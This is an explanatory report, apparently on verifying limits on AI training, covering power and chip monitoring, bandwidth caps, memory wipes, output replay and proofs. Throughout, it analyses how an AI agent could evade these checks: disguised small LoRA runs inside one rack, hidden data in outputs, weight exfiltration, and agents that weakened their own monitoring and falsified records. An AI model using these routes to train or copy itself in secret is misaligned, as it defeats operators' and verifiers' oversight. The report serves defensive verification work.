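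Kimpson observed one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes, when it was running inference. Kimpson observed no false alarms in that time, but so short a test can't rule out a rate of about six an hour per chip.

The method depends on good recordings of the permitted work. If the verifier leaves out a permitted task, the monitor will usually raise alarms whenever the chip does that task, so the mistake is obvious. Training on the chip while the verifier is recording is more dangerous. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold made one kind of hidden run undetectable, without causing extra alarms. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor regularly with known training that closely resembles the permitted work.

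An alarm here means the chip did something undeclared, which may not be training. For example, the monitor sounded an alarm almost continuously during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares this to nuclear safeguards, where an anomaly prompts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. The experiment used one small model on one chip and didn't include diluted LoRA, the disguise that worked best in the earlier studies.

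### Watching a whole building for a day

Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated large training runs and tested a program that looks for the once-a-second rhythm in repeated readings of the building's power. The program can follow the rhythm when it speeds up or slows down. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it detected undisguised training in at least 96 per cent of five-minute windows. The most effective disguise, which made the amount of work in each step irregular, hid training in up to 73 per cent of windows.

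To judge a whole day, Kimpson and colleagues compared each window's score with 5,000 scores from simulated periods without a large training run. Each window multiplied a running total by between one half and about 35, raising it if the score was in the top quarter and lowering it otherwise. The alarm went off when the total reached 1,000, so two extreme windows in a row could trigger it, as could a long series of mildly suspicious ones. Only about 0.1 per cent of days without a large training run set off the alarm.

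When training runs used the best disguise, monitoring power and chip readings caught 44 per cent of them within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. Watching for longer wouldn't have helped in 25 of the 200 simulated runs, because the evidence didn't build up over time. In small-scale tests, the same disguise increased the computation needed to reach the same training result by 93 per cent.

These results come from simulated power data, and the false-alarm rate assumes that errors in different windows are independent. Kimpson and colleagues say a real building could have persistent background patterns that break this assumption. An operator could also smooth out the rhythm by putting batteries between the chips and the meter. Some datacentres may install such batteries anyway to protect the electricity grid.

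### What an agent's training run would look like

An agent deceiving an honest operator is much like the cloud tenant that Rahman and Tajdari consider. A tenant controls the programs it runs on a rented chip, but not the hardware or the system underneath, so it can't easily falsify the readings. An agent also can't install batteries or move a probe. Because the operator is honest, it can make clean recordings for Kimpson's method, as long as no agent is training at the time.

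This protection is weaker against an agent that helps run the datacentre. OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring in October 2026 without touching any hardware. The readings and alerts should therefore go to a system that agents can't change.

An agent's training run would probably be small, so a power meter for the whole building would be nearly useless for detecting it. Fine-tuning on one chip lacks the pauses that occur when thousands of chips exchange gradients. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm of training on a single A100 changed its power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. In their simulations, they counted small training and fine-tuning runs as innocent background activity. To catch an agent, the operator would need to monitor each chip, which is fairly cheap because the chips have built-in sensors.

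At that level, even a short run may be long enough to detect. The 13-minute LoRA run from the earlier example fills 26 windows of 30 seconds. If the agent didn't disguise the run, the methods above would probably flag it several times. Whether anyone noticed would depend on how many false alarms came in during the same 15 minutes.

Disguising the training would slow it down, but the delay would matter less to an agent than to a company. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests on an 8-billion-weight model, diluted LoRA processed 65 per cent fewer training tokens a second than full fine-tuning. The 10 million tokens in the 13-minute example would take 20 minutes with full fine-tuning and about 57 minutes with diluted LoRA. Rahman and Tajdari argue that dilution is uneconomic at the scale of frontier models, which is plausible, but an agent with an unattended chip might easily have an hour to spare. An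 agent would also most likely choose LoRA for its training, because it needs so little memory.

However, detection rates were lowest when researchers could examine the classifier and refine their disguises against it. An agent would usually get only one attempt and no feedback, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their records clumsily. An operator can make training harder to disguise by keeping its classifier and thresholds secret.

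An honest operator can also resolve false alarms more easily than an outside verifier can. It can look up which job was running on the chip and who started it, and a program could clear most alarms automatically by checking them against the list of approved jobs. A verifier can't trust that list if the operator may be dishonest, so it would need other evidence, such as data from network taps, before dismissing an alarm.

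Power and chip readings can't reveal every way an agent could help with training. If the agent only generates or scores rollouts in a monitored datacentre, and someone updates the weights elsewhere, the sensors will show ordinary inference.

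## Can limits on communication and memory stop inference machines from training?

Power and chip readings can reveal training but don't slow it down. A verifier could also alter the datacentre so that training a large model there would take impractically long, while customers still got their answers. Such proposals rely on large training runs moving far more data between machines than inference does.

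### Why training needs fast cables

AI datacentres keep their chips in racks. One current Nvidia rack holds 72 GB200 chips, with extremely fast links between them. A second network connects the racks, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates its speed at roughly 400 gigabytes a second. A third, slower network carries customers' requests and the model's answers.

In a large training run, each rack or group of racks holds a copy of the model and works through its own share of the batch. The copies have to combine their gradients before they update the weights, or they would become different models. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so it is about as big as the model. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per number, each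 copy would send and receive about 1.3 terabytes at every step, and a step takes roughly ten seconds.

Copies of a model that serve customers don't need to exchange data with each other. They receive prompts and send back text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figures imply that a rack of 72 chips, each producing 10,000 tokens a second, needs about 1.4 megabytes a second of bandwidth, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what training needs.

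A verifier could therefore remove the fast cables between racks and cap the traffic on the slower ones. Plan A would do both. Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes a second for each rack, and somebody tries to train a model with a trillion weights. Even at one byte per weight, a rack would need more than a day to send a single update:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 10,000,000 bytes per second = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

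A large run needs thousands of updates at the very least. Ten thousand would take 32 years.

A cap also intrudes less on privacy than most other checks, because the device on the cable only has to count bytes. The traffic can stay encrypted, so nobody has to read customers' conversations or see the company's weights.

### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on two machines with two A100 chips each. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty, supervised the work. When they trained an 8-billion-weight model across both machines, the machines exchanged 1 to 3 gigabytes a second. A model answering questions averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Of the permitted kinds of work, generating pictures needed the most traffic, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second. Generating video needed less because each clip takes so long to compute.

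They settled on a limit of 1 megabyte a second. Loading the approved model at the start exceeded it, so a real system would need an exception. They suggest it could load weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would first check that the weights are allowed.

The experiment confirms the difference in traffic but doesn't show that an inspector could rely on the measurement. The monitor was ordinary software running on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". A real limit would need a physical device on each cable and inspections for undeclared links.

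### Training that communicates rarely

The 32-year figure assumes that the copies combine their gradients at every step, which isn't necessary. In DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers introduced in 2023, each copy trains by itself for many steps. The copies then combine the total changes in their weights and continue from the result.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran a version with one exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which their alarm easily caught. This basic version made no effort to keep the bursts small, so it is weak evidence about what a determined operator could do. A hard cap on transfer speed would have been more of an obstacle than the alarm. Moving 100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte a second takes 28 hours, whereas the ordinary run probably moved its 10 terabytes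 in about an hour and a half.

The largest published run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that contributors trained over ordinary internet connections (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Up to 20 groups of chips took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s. Each group trained alone for 30 steps, or 20 minutes, then compressed its changes more than 146-fold and shared them. Sharing reportedly took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, reached 82 per cent with a model one seventh the size.

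Each group could send at most 110 megabits a second, or about 14 megabytes, which is close to the cap in the 28-hour example. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with that speed. At the stated compression, one group's update would be about 2 gigabytes and take nearly two and a half minutes to send. Receiving the other 19 updates would take about ten minutes at the stated download speed. But even with ten-minute exchanges, the chips would spend two thirds of the time computing, so the run would still be practical.

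Covenant-72B is about as good as Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in a normal datacentre on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and 80.6 per cent on a test of everyday reasoning, while Llama-2-70B scored 65.6 and 84.3 per cent. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, because the models differ in their data and training recipes. Llama-2-70B dates from 2023 and is far behind current models.

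Google DeepMind has made a fairer comparison, using smaller models. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 9 billion weights both ways and found no meaningful difference in quality, although the new method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth. They mainly wanted to keep training runs going when chips fail, so companies have commercial reasons to improve these methods whatever governments decide about caps.

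### How tight a cap would have to be

Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half of what the draft treaty would allow for a new model but only about one two-hundredth of a very large training run. Nobody has published evidence that the method works with thousands of racks. If it did, and if the same compression worked on a model with a trillion weights, an update would shrink to about 27 gigabytes. Suppose that the racks exchange updates every 30 steps and that each step takes ten seconds, so they compute for five minutes between exchanges. The effect then depends almost entirely on the cap:

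| Cap per rack | Time to send a full update | Time to send a compressed update | Slowdown with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 3.2 days | About 900-fold |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 7.6 hours | About 90-fold |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 46 minutes | About 10-fold |
| 125 megabytes a second | 2.2 hours | 3.7 minutes | Less than twofold |

These slowdowns are rough estimates. They include only the time to send an update, assuming that the chips sit idle during the transfer, and leave out any loss of quality from combining so many copies.

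The proposed caps vary this much because people make different assumptions about what inference needs. Joshua Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests 100 kilobytes a second, based on Google's text traffic in late 2025, which averaged about 20 kilobytes a second per rack. But a busy rack can need far more than the average. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate of 1.4 megabytes a second for 72 chips is 14 times Clymer's cap and exceeds the limit they chose for their own four-chip test.

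*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, which hopes to build such a system, recommends a relatively loose cap of 125 megabytes a second. Lucid bases this on its calculation that a fully loaded rack needs 5 to 6 megabytes a second for text, and 30 to 60 if customers send a lot of images. Agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots would push traffic towards the higher figures. A regime that wants to keep these agents running may have to set a cap high enough to permit low-communication training.

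*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also finds that moderate bandwidth caps achieve little. It models a developer who reaches 10²⁵ FLOP using many small sites connected over the internet, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s. The hardware would cost $12.9 million if every site had 125 megabytes a second, $30.7 million at 12.5 megabytes a second, and $2.79 billion at 1.25. The same cap would hold back a rack more, because a rack has more computing power than one of these sites.

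The model extrapolates a long way, because Rahman fitted its main parts to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights. An early version assumed 16-fold compression, and Rahman had to change this to 150-fold after Covenant-72B appeared, which shows how quickly a safe-looking cap could become outdated.

Lucid's design limits memory as well as bandwidth. Each rack would have only enough memory to serve the largest approved model. A router would send requests to racks at random, so that one rack couldn't easily pass data to another. In Lucid's example, training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take about 480 terabytes of memory, but a rack's chips have only 13.5. A single copy of the model would have to span dozens of racks, which would need to exchange data constantly. Lucid estimates that this would slow training at least 350-fold.

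That would be a strong deterrent, but Lucid hasn't built the system yet, and it used Claude to generate the estimate. The figure also applies only to models too large for one rack. Lucid says its cap and router would still keep smaller models from training efficiently across many racks. The last row of the table makes this doubtful, at least for the cap.

### Wiping the memory

Regular memory wipes would make a cap more effective. After each wipe, a rack would reload an approved model through a fast, supervised channel. Any other data would have to come in again through the capped connection, and the results of any training since the last wipe would be lost unless the rack had already sent them out. The most new data a rack could receive between wipes is the cap multiplied by the interval. With daily wipes and a cap of 10 megabytes a second, that is 864 gigabytes, nearly the size of a trillion-weight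 model. With wipes every five minutes and a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, it is 30 megabytes.

*Memory Wipes*, from Amodo Design, an engineering company that builds verification prototypes, describes how a verifier can check that a machine's memory has been wiped without relying on the operator's word. The verifier sends the machine a short random seed, from which the machine calculates enough numbers to fill all its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each answer. A machine that has stored all the numbers can reply at once, but one that kept a secret checkpoint in the same space would have to recalculate the missing numbers, which the method makes too slow. Every part of the system has to be full at the same time, because otherwise the operator could move the checkpoint around during the wipe.

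The calculation is demanding because the machine discards most of the numbers it produces and keeps only those that are hard to recalculate. In one set-up, filling 130 gigabytes would have taken 61 hours. Amodo sped this up by dividing the memory into blocks and processing them in parallel. It estimates from tests on H200 machines that wiping one GB200 server would take 43 minutes, not counting the disks.

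Disks take much longer to wipe. Amodo filled a one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, but the drive slowed down after the first 12 gigabytes and averaged about 160 megabytes a second. At that rate, filling 15 terabytes would take more than 24 hours. This is an estimate from one drive rather than a measurement from wiping a rack, and writing to several drives at once might shorten the time.

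It is also unclear how much data would survive a wipe. Amodo expects to get the unwiped part below about one gigabyte by running a minimal operating system. But disks have spare capacity that a computer can't normally reach. By one reading of Amodo's estimates, an operator who had tampered with the disks could keep more than 100 terabytes across a full rack, enough for many copies of a large model.

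Keeping disks out of the inference racks would largely solve both problems, and Amodo is looking into designs that do this. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would then take up about 3 per cent of a rack's working time. Wiping every few minutes would be impossible without a much faster method.

### The objection from reinforcement learning

Caps target the exchange of gradients, but most of the chip time in reinforcement learning goes to generating rollouts, which is inference. Clymer points out that an operator could generate the rollouts on monitored racks and update the weights on a small number of hidden chips. If 5 per cent of the operator's chips were hidden, those chips couldn't train on everything the other 95 per cent produced. But a model learns very little from most rollouts, and several papers that Clymer cites suggest that training on a small, well-chosen share works about as well as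 training on all of them.

The operator would still have to move new versions of the model into the monitored racks and rollouts out of them. Clymer thinks the prototypes available at the time of writing left enough slack for this, and that training would hardly slow.

This doesn't help an operator build a much larger model from scratch, because pre-training still depends on exchanging gradients or weights. But a halt that barely restricted reinforcement learning would allow much of the progress its supporters want to stop.

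### Three stricter measures

Clymer proposes three measures and thinks any one of them would probably make this kind of training impractical with current algorithms. Each measure has a threshold based on what the operator would need.

One measure is to leave no spare capacity for secret rollouts. The verifier re-runs some of the declared inference to measure how much computation or memory it uses, then compares the total with what the racks can provide. This is called proof of work or proof of memory. The declared inference has to account for more than 95 per cent of the racks' capacity, because Clymer assumes that about 5 per cent of the operator's chips may be hidden anyway, and a further few per cent on monitored machines would add little. By the same reasoning, the threshold should be stricter if fewer chips are hidden. If only 1.5 per cent were hidden, as Plan A estimates, a 5 per cent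 gap on the monitored machines would give a cheating operator more than three times the capacity of the hidden chips.

Memory is probably easier to account for than computation, because a chip leaves many of its arithmetic circuits idle even during legitimate text generation. A verifier can also check that the rest of the memory holds nothing secret, using the memory test that Monfared and colleagues developed. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes such a check, called memory pinging, as an optional addition to network taps.

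Another measure is to wipe memory every few minutes. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model, so the racks need a steady supply of new versions. At 100 kilobytes a second, a 3-gigabyte piece of a model takes more than eight hours to arrive, and frequent wipes would erase it long before then. Wiping only works with a very tight cap on communication, since the piece would arrive in five minutes at 10 megabytes a second. LoRA weakens the measure further, because the 32 million added weights in the earlier example take up about 64 megabytes and would arrive in 11 minutes even at 100 kilobytes a second.

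The remaining measure is to stop rollouts from leaving the racks unnoticed. Verifiers can recompute a sample of outputs to check that the approved model produced them, but small unexplained differences remain, and an operator could hide data in them. In the prototypes that Clymer considered, about 1 per cent of the output could serve as a hidden channel, which might be enough for an operator who only wants the best rollouts. Clymer wants to reduce this to below 0.01 per cent, which would let out fewer than one rollout in 10,000. In published experiments, results start to get worse when training uses only one rollout in 16.

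A narrow channel restricts the transfer of model weights much more than the transfer of text. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years to pass through a leak of 5 kilobits a second. The same leak could carry 54 megabytes of text a day, which is more than enough for the 10 million tokens in the earlier LoRA example.

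Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around these measures, unless AI speeds up the research. The essay originally left open whether anyone could get the measures ready at short notice, because nobody had demonstrated one that met its threshold. In a note added later, Clymer described quick development as feasible, predicted prototypes of some of the measures within a few months, and singled out proof of memory and recomputation as probably workable. Clymer didn't single out memory wipes, which is consistent with Amodo's finding that they are slow.

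### A small run inside one rack

All these limits apply either to data that crosses the boundary of a rack or to large amounts of capacity within it. An agent's training run could avoid both. The 13-minute LoRA run from the earlier example needs one chip and exchanges nothing with other racks. Its training text is about 40 megabytes, which could be sent into the rack in 40 seconds at 1 megabyte per second. The agent could also write the text inside the rack, and the finished weights could stay there.

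Clymer's thresholds wouldn't reliably stop this run either. One chip out of 72 is 1.4 per cent of a rack, well within the 5 per cent that proof of work would leave unexplained. Memory wipes every few minutes would interrupt the run, but daily wipes would usually come too late. Daily wipes would still delete the result, so the agent would have to save a copy elsewhere or train again the next day.

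The people who designed these limits had other threats in mind, so this gap isn't an oversight. Clymer writes about companies and governments that keep training in secret, and Rahman about a well-funded developer. Lucid explicitly leaves out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning within one rack and any model that fits in a rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list small training runs inside a cluster among the things their limits don't prevent, and warn that the limits may also fail against LoRA.

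Even a perfect cap on communication between racks couldn't enforce the draft treaty's limits on fine-tuning, because an operator could reach them within one rack. If a rack's 72 chips each managed 470 trillion operations a second, the rate reported earlier for Nvidia's B300, they would pass the treaty's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in three and a half days. They would reach its 10²³ ceiling for further training of an existing model in about five weeks.

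A cap would still slow an agent that tried to copy a full model out of a rack. At 1 megabyte a second, copying a trillion-weight model would take 12 days, which gives an honest operator time to notice. The small file that LoRA produces could be copied out in about a minute, but it is of little use without the original model.

Lucid's design would restrict agents most by requiring that the racks only run approved models. Separate machines outside would carry out any web search or program that an agent requests. Lucid expects this to be the most burdensome requirement for AI companies, although many deployed agents already work in roughly this way. The requirement would keep most agents' programs away from AI chips, however loose the bandwidth cap is. The exception is an agent that helps maintain the software inside the racks, because the operator has to let its code in.

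## Can recomputing outputs prove that only approved models ran?

Replay can show whether a sample of the text leaving a rack came from an approved model or a secret one. The verifier runs the approved model again on a recorded input and checks whether it produces the recorded output. A bandwidth cap can't show this because it limits all data equally, whichever model produced it.

MIRI's system overview, a working draft by Naci Cankaya, describes the whole procedure. It assumes that the operator and the verifier are rival states with excellent hackers, and that each would cheat if it expected to get away with it.

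### From the cable to the verdict

Network taps sit on every cable that connects a group of a few hundred AI chips to the outside world. As data passes, the tap calculates a hash of each chunk, which is a short string used to identify it. The same data always produces the same hash, any change produces a different one, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash. The tap sends the verifier only the hashes, not customers' conversations or the company's files.

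The operator keeps the data itself and a list of what each stretch of traffic was, such as the answer to a particular prompt. It can't change these records later without being detected, because they would no longer match the hashes.

The verifier can then pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The operator enters the data into isolated machines inside the datacentre, one each from the operator, the verifier and a third party. Each machine checks the data against the hashes, reruns the declared model on the input and compares the result with the recorded output. It also checks that the model is on the approved list. The machines release a verdict only if they agree, and by default the verdict contains no customer data.

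An operator that can't produce the data fails the check. A rerun that gives a different output is more ambiguous, because either a hardware fault or a lie could explain it. But both sides can repeat the calculation, so a mismatch is easier to resolve than a strange power reading.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. A simple splitter made of fused glass fibre copies the tap's signal to the operator, who can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. An operator could still hide messages in the timing of the data or in spare header fields, so Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, add a device that releases data on a fixed schedule and overwrites those fields. Nobody has built the full device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could demonstrate it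 in a few months.

Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the datacentre's outer edge would cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the datacentre itself. Tapping the cables between chips would be harder because those cables carry far more data.

### How many outputs to check

The verifier can catch large-scale cheating with a fairly small random sample. If a fraction f of the outputs is illicit and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

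1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose one output in a thousand comes from an unapproved model and the verifier checks 5,000 outputs. Each check has a 99.9 per cent chance of landing on a legitimate output, so the chance that all 5,000 do is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 per cent. The verifier therefore catches the operator about 99.3 per cent of the time. The total number of outputs hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

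| Illicit share of outputs | 1,000 checks | 5,000 checks | 50,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.3% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 39.3% | 99.3% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The checks need little compute. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, and records of 6,000 tokens each, 5,000 checks take 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about four hours on one H100 at the rate used earlier.

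The last row of the table applies to an agent. MIRI's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. An agent that split up a 64-megabyte LoRA file and sent it out in place of ordinary 600-token answers would need about 27,000 of them. That is roughly 1.6 in a million of a day's answers, so 5,000 random checks would find one less than 1 per cent of the time. Random sampling is suited to catching an operator that runs a secret model for months, but it is a poor way to find a one-off transfer like this. Filters that look for gibberish might do better.

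### Why an honest rerun can disagree

All this assumes that the same computation gives the same result, which often isn't true. Chips round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps only four digits rounds 1,000 plus 0.4 back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

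The order in which an AI chip adds numbers depends partly on its batch size, meaning how many requests it is handling at once, which changes with demand. The resulting differences in output are usually tiny. In models that turn text into lists of numbers, *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found changes of about one ten-millionth at full precision, but up to 0.03 in a compressed model. Even a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words a model picks, and everything after that word then changes as well. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical runs of a large model gave 80 different answers, with deliberate randomness switched off.

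A cheating operator could choose words that carry a hidden message and blame any mismatch on these rounding differences.

Karvonen and colleagues make the excuse much weaker. Models normally pick each token partly at random, using numbers that the software calculates from a starting number called a seed. If the operator records the seed, the verifier can reproduce the choices. The verifier can feed the prompt and the recorded answer into the model together and get the probabilities for every position in a single pass, which is often three to five times as efficient as generating the answer again. In their tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three candidate tokens.

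A few hundred tokens were enough to tell a model from a heavily compressed copy. A LoRA-trained copy would probably be detectable too, if the training changed its answers on the sampled text. A copy that behaves differently only in rare situations could pass most such checks.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a thief who controls an inference server and hides the model's weights in its answers. On a model with 30 billion weights, the method cut the information the thief could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of what the answers could otherwise carry. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

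This is less reassuring for a very large datacentre. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips at full output would still leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send the same model out of the datacentre in under three days. The two estimates roughly agree, because that many chips would produce about 140 times as much text as the first estimate assumes. A leak of 0.5 per cent is also 50 times the limit that *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets for hidden rollouts.

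### Making the rerun exact

A better solution is to remove the uncertainty. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested two common inference programs and found that nearly all the variation is predictable. The results were identical to the last bit when five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the weights, the way the model was split across chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the operator has to log one extra number for each pass through the model.

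The exceptions came from operations in which parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found these operations only in certain routines for compressed models, and an operator can usually switch to another routine.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates Nvidia's chips on ordinary processors, down to each rounding step. In one test of a 4-billion-weight model, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values without error. A verifier could therefore check the work of an Nvidia chip without owning or trusting one. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 checks a day would need about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many once the extra computation needed to imitate the chip is included.

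The imitation program doesn't yet handle models that use only some of their weights for each token, as most frontier models do. Cankaya expects that adding them will require no new kinds of arithmetic, and large models of this type gave identical results in repeated runs on real chips. The program also can't reproduce the backward pass used in training. This limitation matters under a treaty that permits some training, but not under a strict ban.

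Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because companies mix chips and software. That fairly describes today's market, where nobody requires companies to log their batch sizes, but a treaty could require it. Companies also have their own reasons to want repeatable results. Cankaya cites a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that its V4 model gives the same results at any batch size with very little loss of speed.

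DeepSeek's approach makes rounding independent of the batch size, which removes a clue that a verifier could use. When rounding depends on the batch size, the verifier can tell from the results whether an operator added an undeclared request to the declared ones. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require operators to use software that rounds this way.

### Telling training from inference without reading the program

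A successful rerun proves that a declared program turned the recorded input into the recorded output, but that program could have been a training step, which can be rerun just as well as inference. If the verifier's machine has access to the weights and the code, it can compare them with an approved list. But a company may refuse to give a rival state's machine that access.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a test that doesn't depend on reading the program. The test is whether a datacentre's work is compartmentalised, meaning that it divides into separate jobs and the operator can reproduce each one from a small input with limited computation.

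Inference has this property. The operator commits to the weights and code in advance, so an answer depends only on those and on the text of the conversation. Even a million-token conversation is only a few megabytes.

A training step starts from weights that earlier steps have already changed. Reproducing it would require the operator to supply the training run's entire current state. At 16 bytes per weight, that is 16 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights, or about four million times the size of the longest conversation. Starting from the original weights and repeating every earlier step instead would take far too much computation. Reuter and colleagues argue that no frontier training run could pass the test, even with an algorithm designed to evade it.

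The gap is much narrower for small runs. The state of the LoRA run from the earlier examples takes up about half a gigabyte, not counting the frozen weights, and the complete run needs 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A large model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP just to read a million tokens, so a computation limit loose enough for the longest agent tasks would come close to allowing an entire small training run as a single job. Compartmentalisation can rule out frontier training, but it must be combined with a list of approved weights to rule out much else.

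### Proofs that reveal nothing else

With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator could prove mathematically that the model it committed to produced a given output from a given input. The verifier could check the proof without learning anything about the weights, so none of the verifier's machines would have to handle the operator's secrets.

The obstacle is how long the proofs take to compute. MIRI cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. The chip can run the pass itself in a fraction of a second. Karvonen and colleagues consider such proofs impractical and cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days.

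MIRI's draft reaches a more hopeful conclusion because the operator would have to produce proofs for only a random sample of requests. It calculates that 100 chips out of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. A model 100 times as large would need ten times as many chips if the computation needed per proof keeps growing with model size as it has so far.

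The two assessments differ mainly in what one proof covers. The 18-day figure is based on a separate proof for every token, which would limit MIRI's 100 chips to about five answers a day. MIRI assumes that one proof covers a whole request. That seems reasonable, since ordinary replay also checks an answer in one pass, but the arithmetic of reading an answer differs slightly from that of generating it. Proofs also use whole numbers, so they don't reproduce the chip's rounding directly. They can imitate it, but MIRI's draft leaves open how much this would add to the already large amount of computation. If a proof omits the exact rounding, the operator can still blame some mismatches on it.

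A treaty that allows limited training would also need proofs about training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues against the common view that such proofs are impractical for the largest models.

### Training that never leaves the machine

Taps record only what crosses the boundary, so if a group of chips trains overnight and sends nothing out, there is no output to replay. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their aim as stopping the results of hidden work from leaving. Exact replay can expose an undeclared request in the same batch as a declared one because the extra request can change the rounding in the declared output. A separate training program that alternates with the model on the same chips wouldn't affect the rounding. Detecting that program requires evidence from inside the machine, such as power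 readings or memory tests.

Even so, an operator gets little from a secret model it can't use. If the operator answered customers with a secret checkpoint, or let its own staff use one over a monitored cable, the outputs wouldn't match any approved model. This is why MIRI's draft applies the approved list to a company's internal use. The checkpoint would be useful only on unmonitored chips, and the operator would have to get it past the taps to move it there. The same applies to a LoRA-trained version that shares the approved model's chips, which counting chips can't detect.

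*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a looser form of this reasoning, arguing that a significant undeclared training run is unlikely if every publicly available model matches a declared one. Such matches would be weak evidence about whether a state had trained a model for its intelligence services and never released it.

Another advantage of matching a model against a list is that it requires no judgement. MIRI's draft also describes hypothetical AI inspectors that would read the replayed text and decide whether somebody used an approved model for a forbidden purpose. A commenter on the proposal doubts that sampling would work as well with such inspectors as with a fixed list of models. This doubt seems justified, because the sampling formula assumes that checking an illicit output always detects it. An AI inspector would sometimes miss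 one, and the text it reads could contain instructions meant to mislead it.

The approved list doesn't stop hidden experiments whose results are short. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could send out about one kilobit a day, roughly a sentence of text, by faking hardware failures at chosen moments. Sending out a large model that way would take millions of years, but a sentence is enough to report which of two training methods worked better.

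### Agents that run programs beside the model

An agent alternates between calling the model and running programs on ordinary processors. Replay works well for the model calls because each has its own input and output, so the verifier can check one call from the middle of a task without repeating the rest. Checking an agent's long records takes more computation, about 17 times as much for 100,000 tokens as for 6,000, but it is still feasible.

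The agent's software is harder to rerun than the model. If the software runs inside the tapped area, the outgoing traffic may contain anything from test results to downloaded files, and some of it will depend on the time of day or on what a website returned. To account for this traffic, the verifier would have to rerun the agent's programs under the same conditions. In its draft, MIRI asks engineers how much of a datacentre's outgoing traffic an operator could realistically make reproducible, and notes that much of that traffic is unrelated to running or training models.

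The operator could move the agents' programs to machines that the taps don't cover. The taps would then capture mostly text going in and out of the model, but nobody would be checking what the programs do.

Replay can confirm that an approved model wrote a piece of code, but it doesn't reveal what the code did, so an approved agent that writes a training script passes the check. The agent might not need an AI chip to run the script. Cankaya gives a peak of about 27 trillion operations a second for a current AMD server processor. At 60 per cent of that, the LoRA run that takes 13 minutes on an H100 would take about five and a half hours. Real speeds could be well below this, but an agent that works overnight might have enough time.

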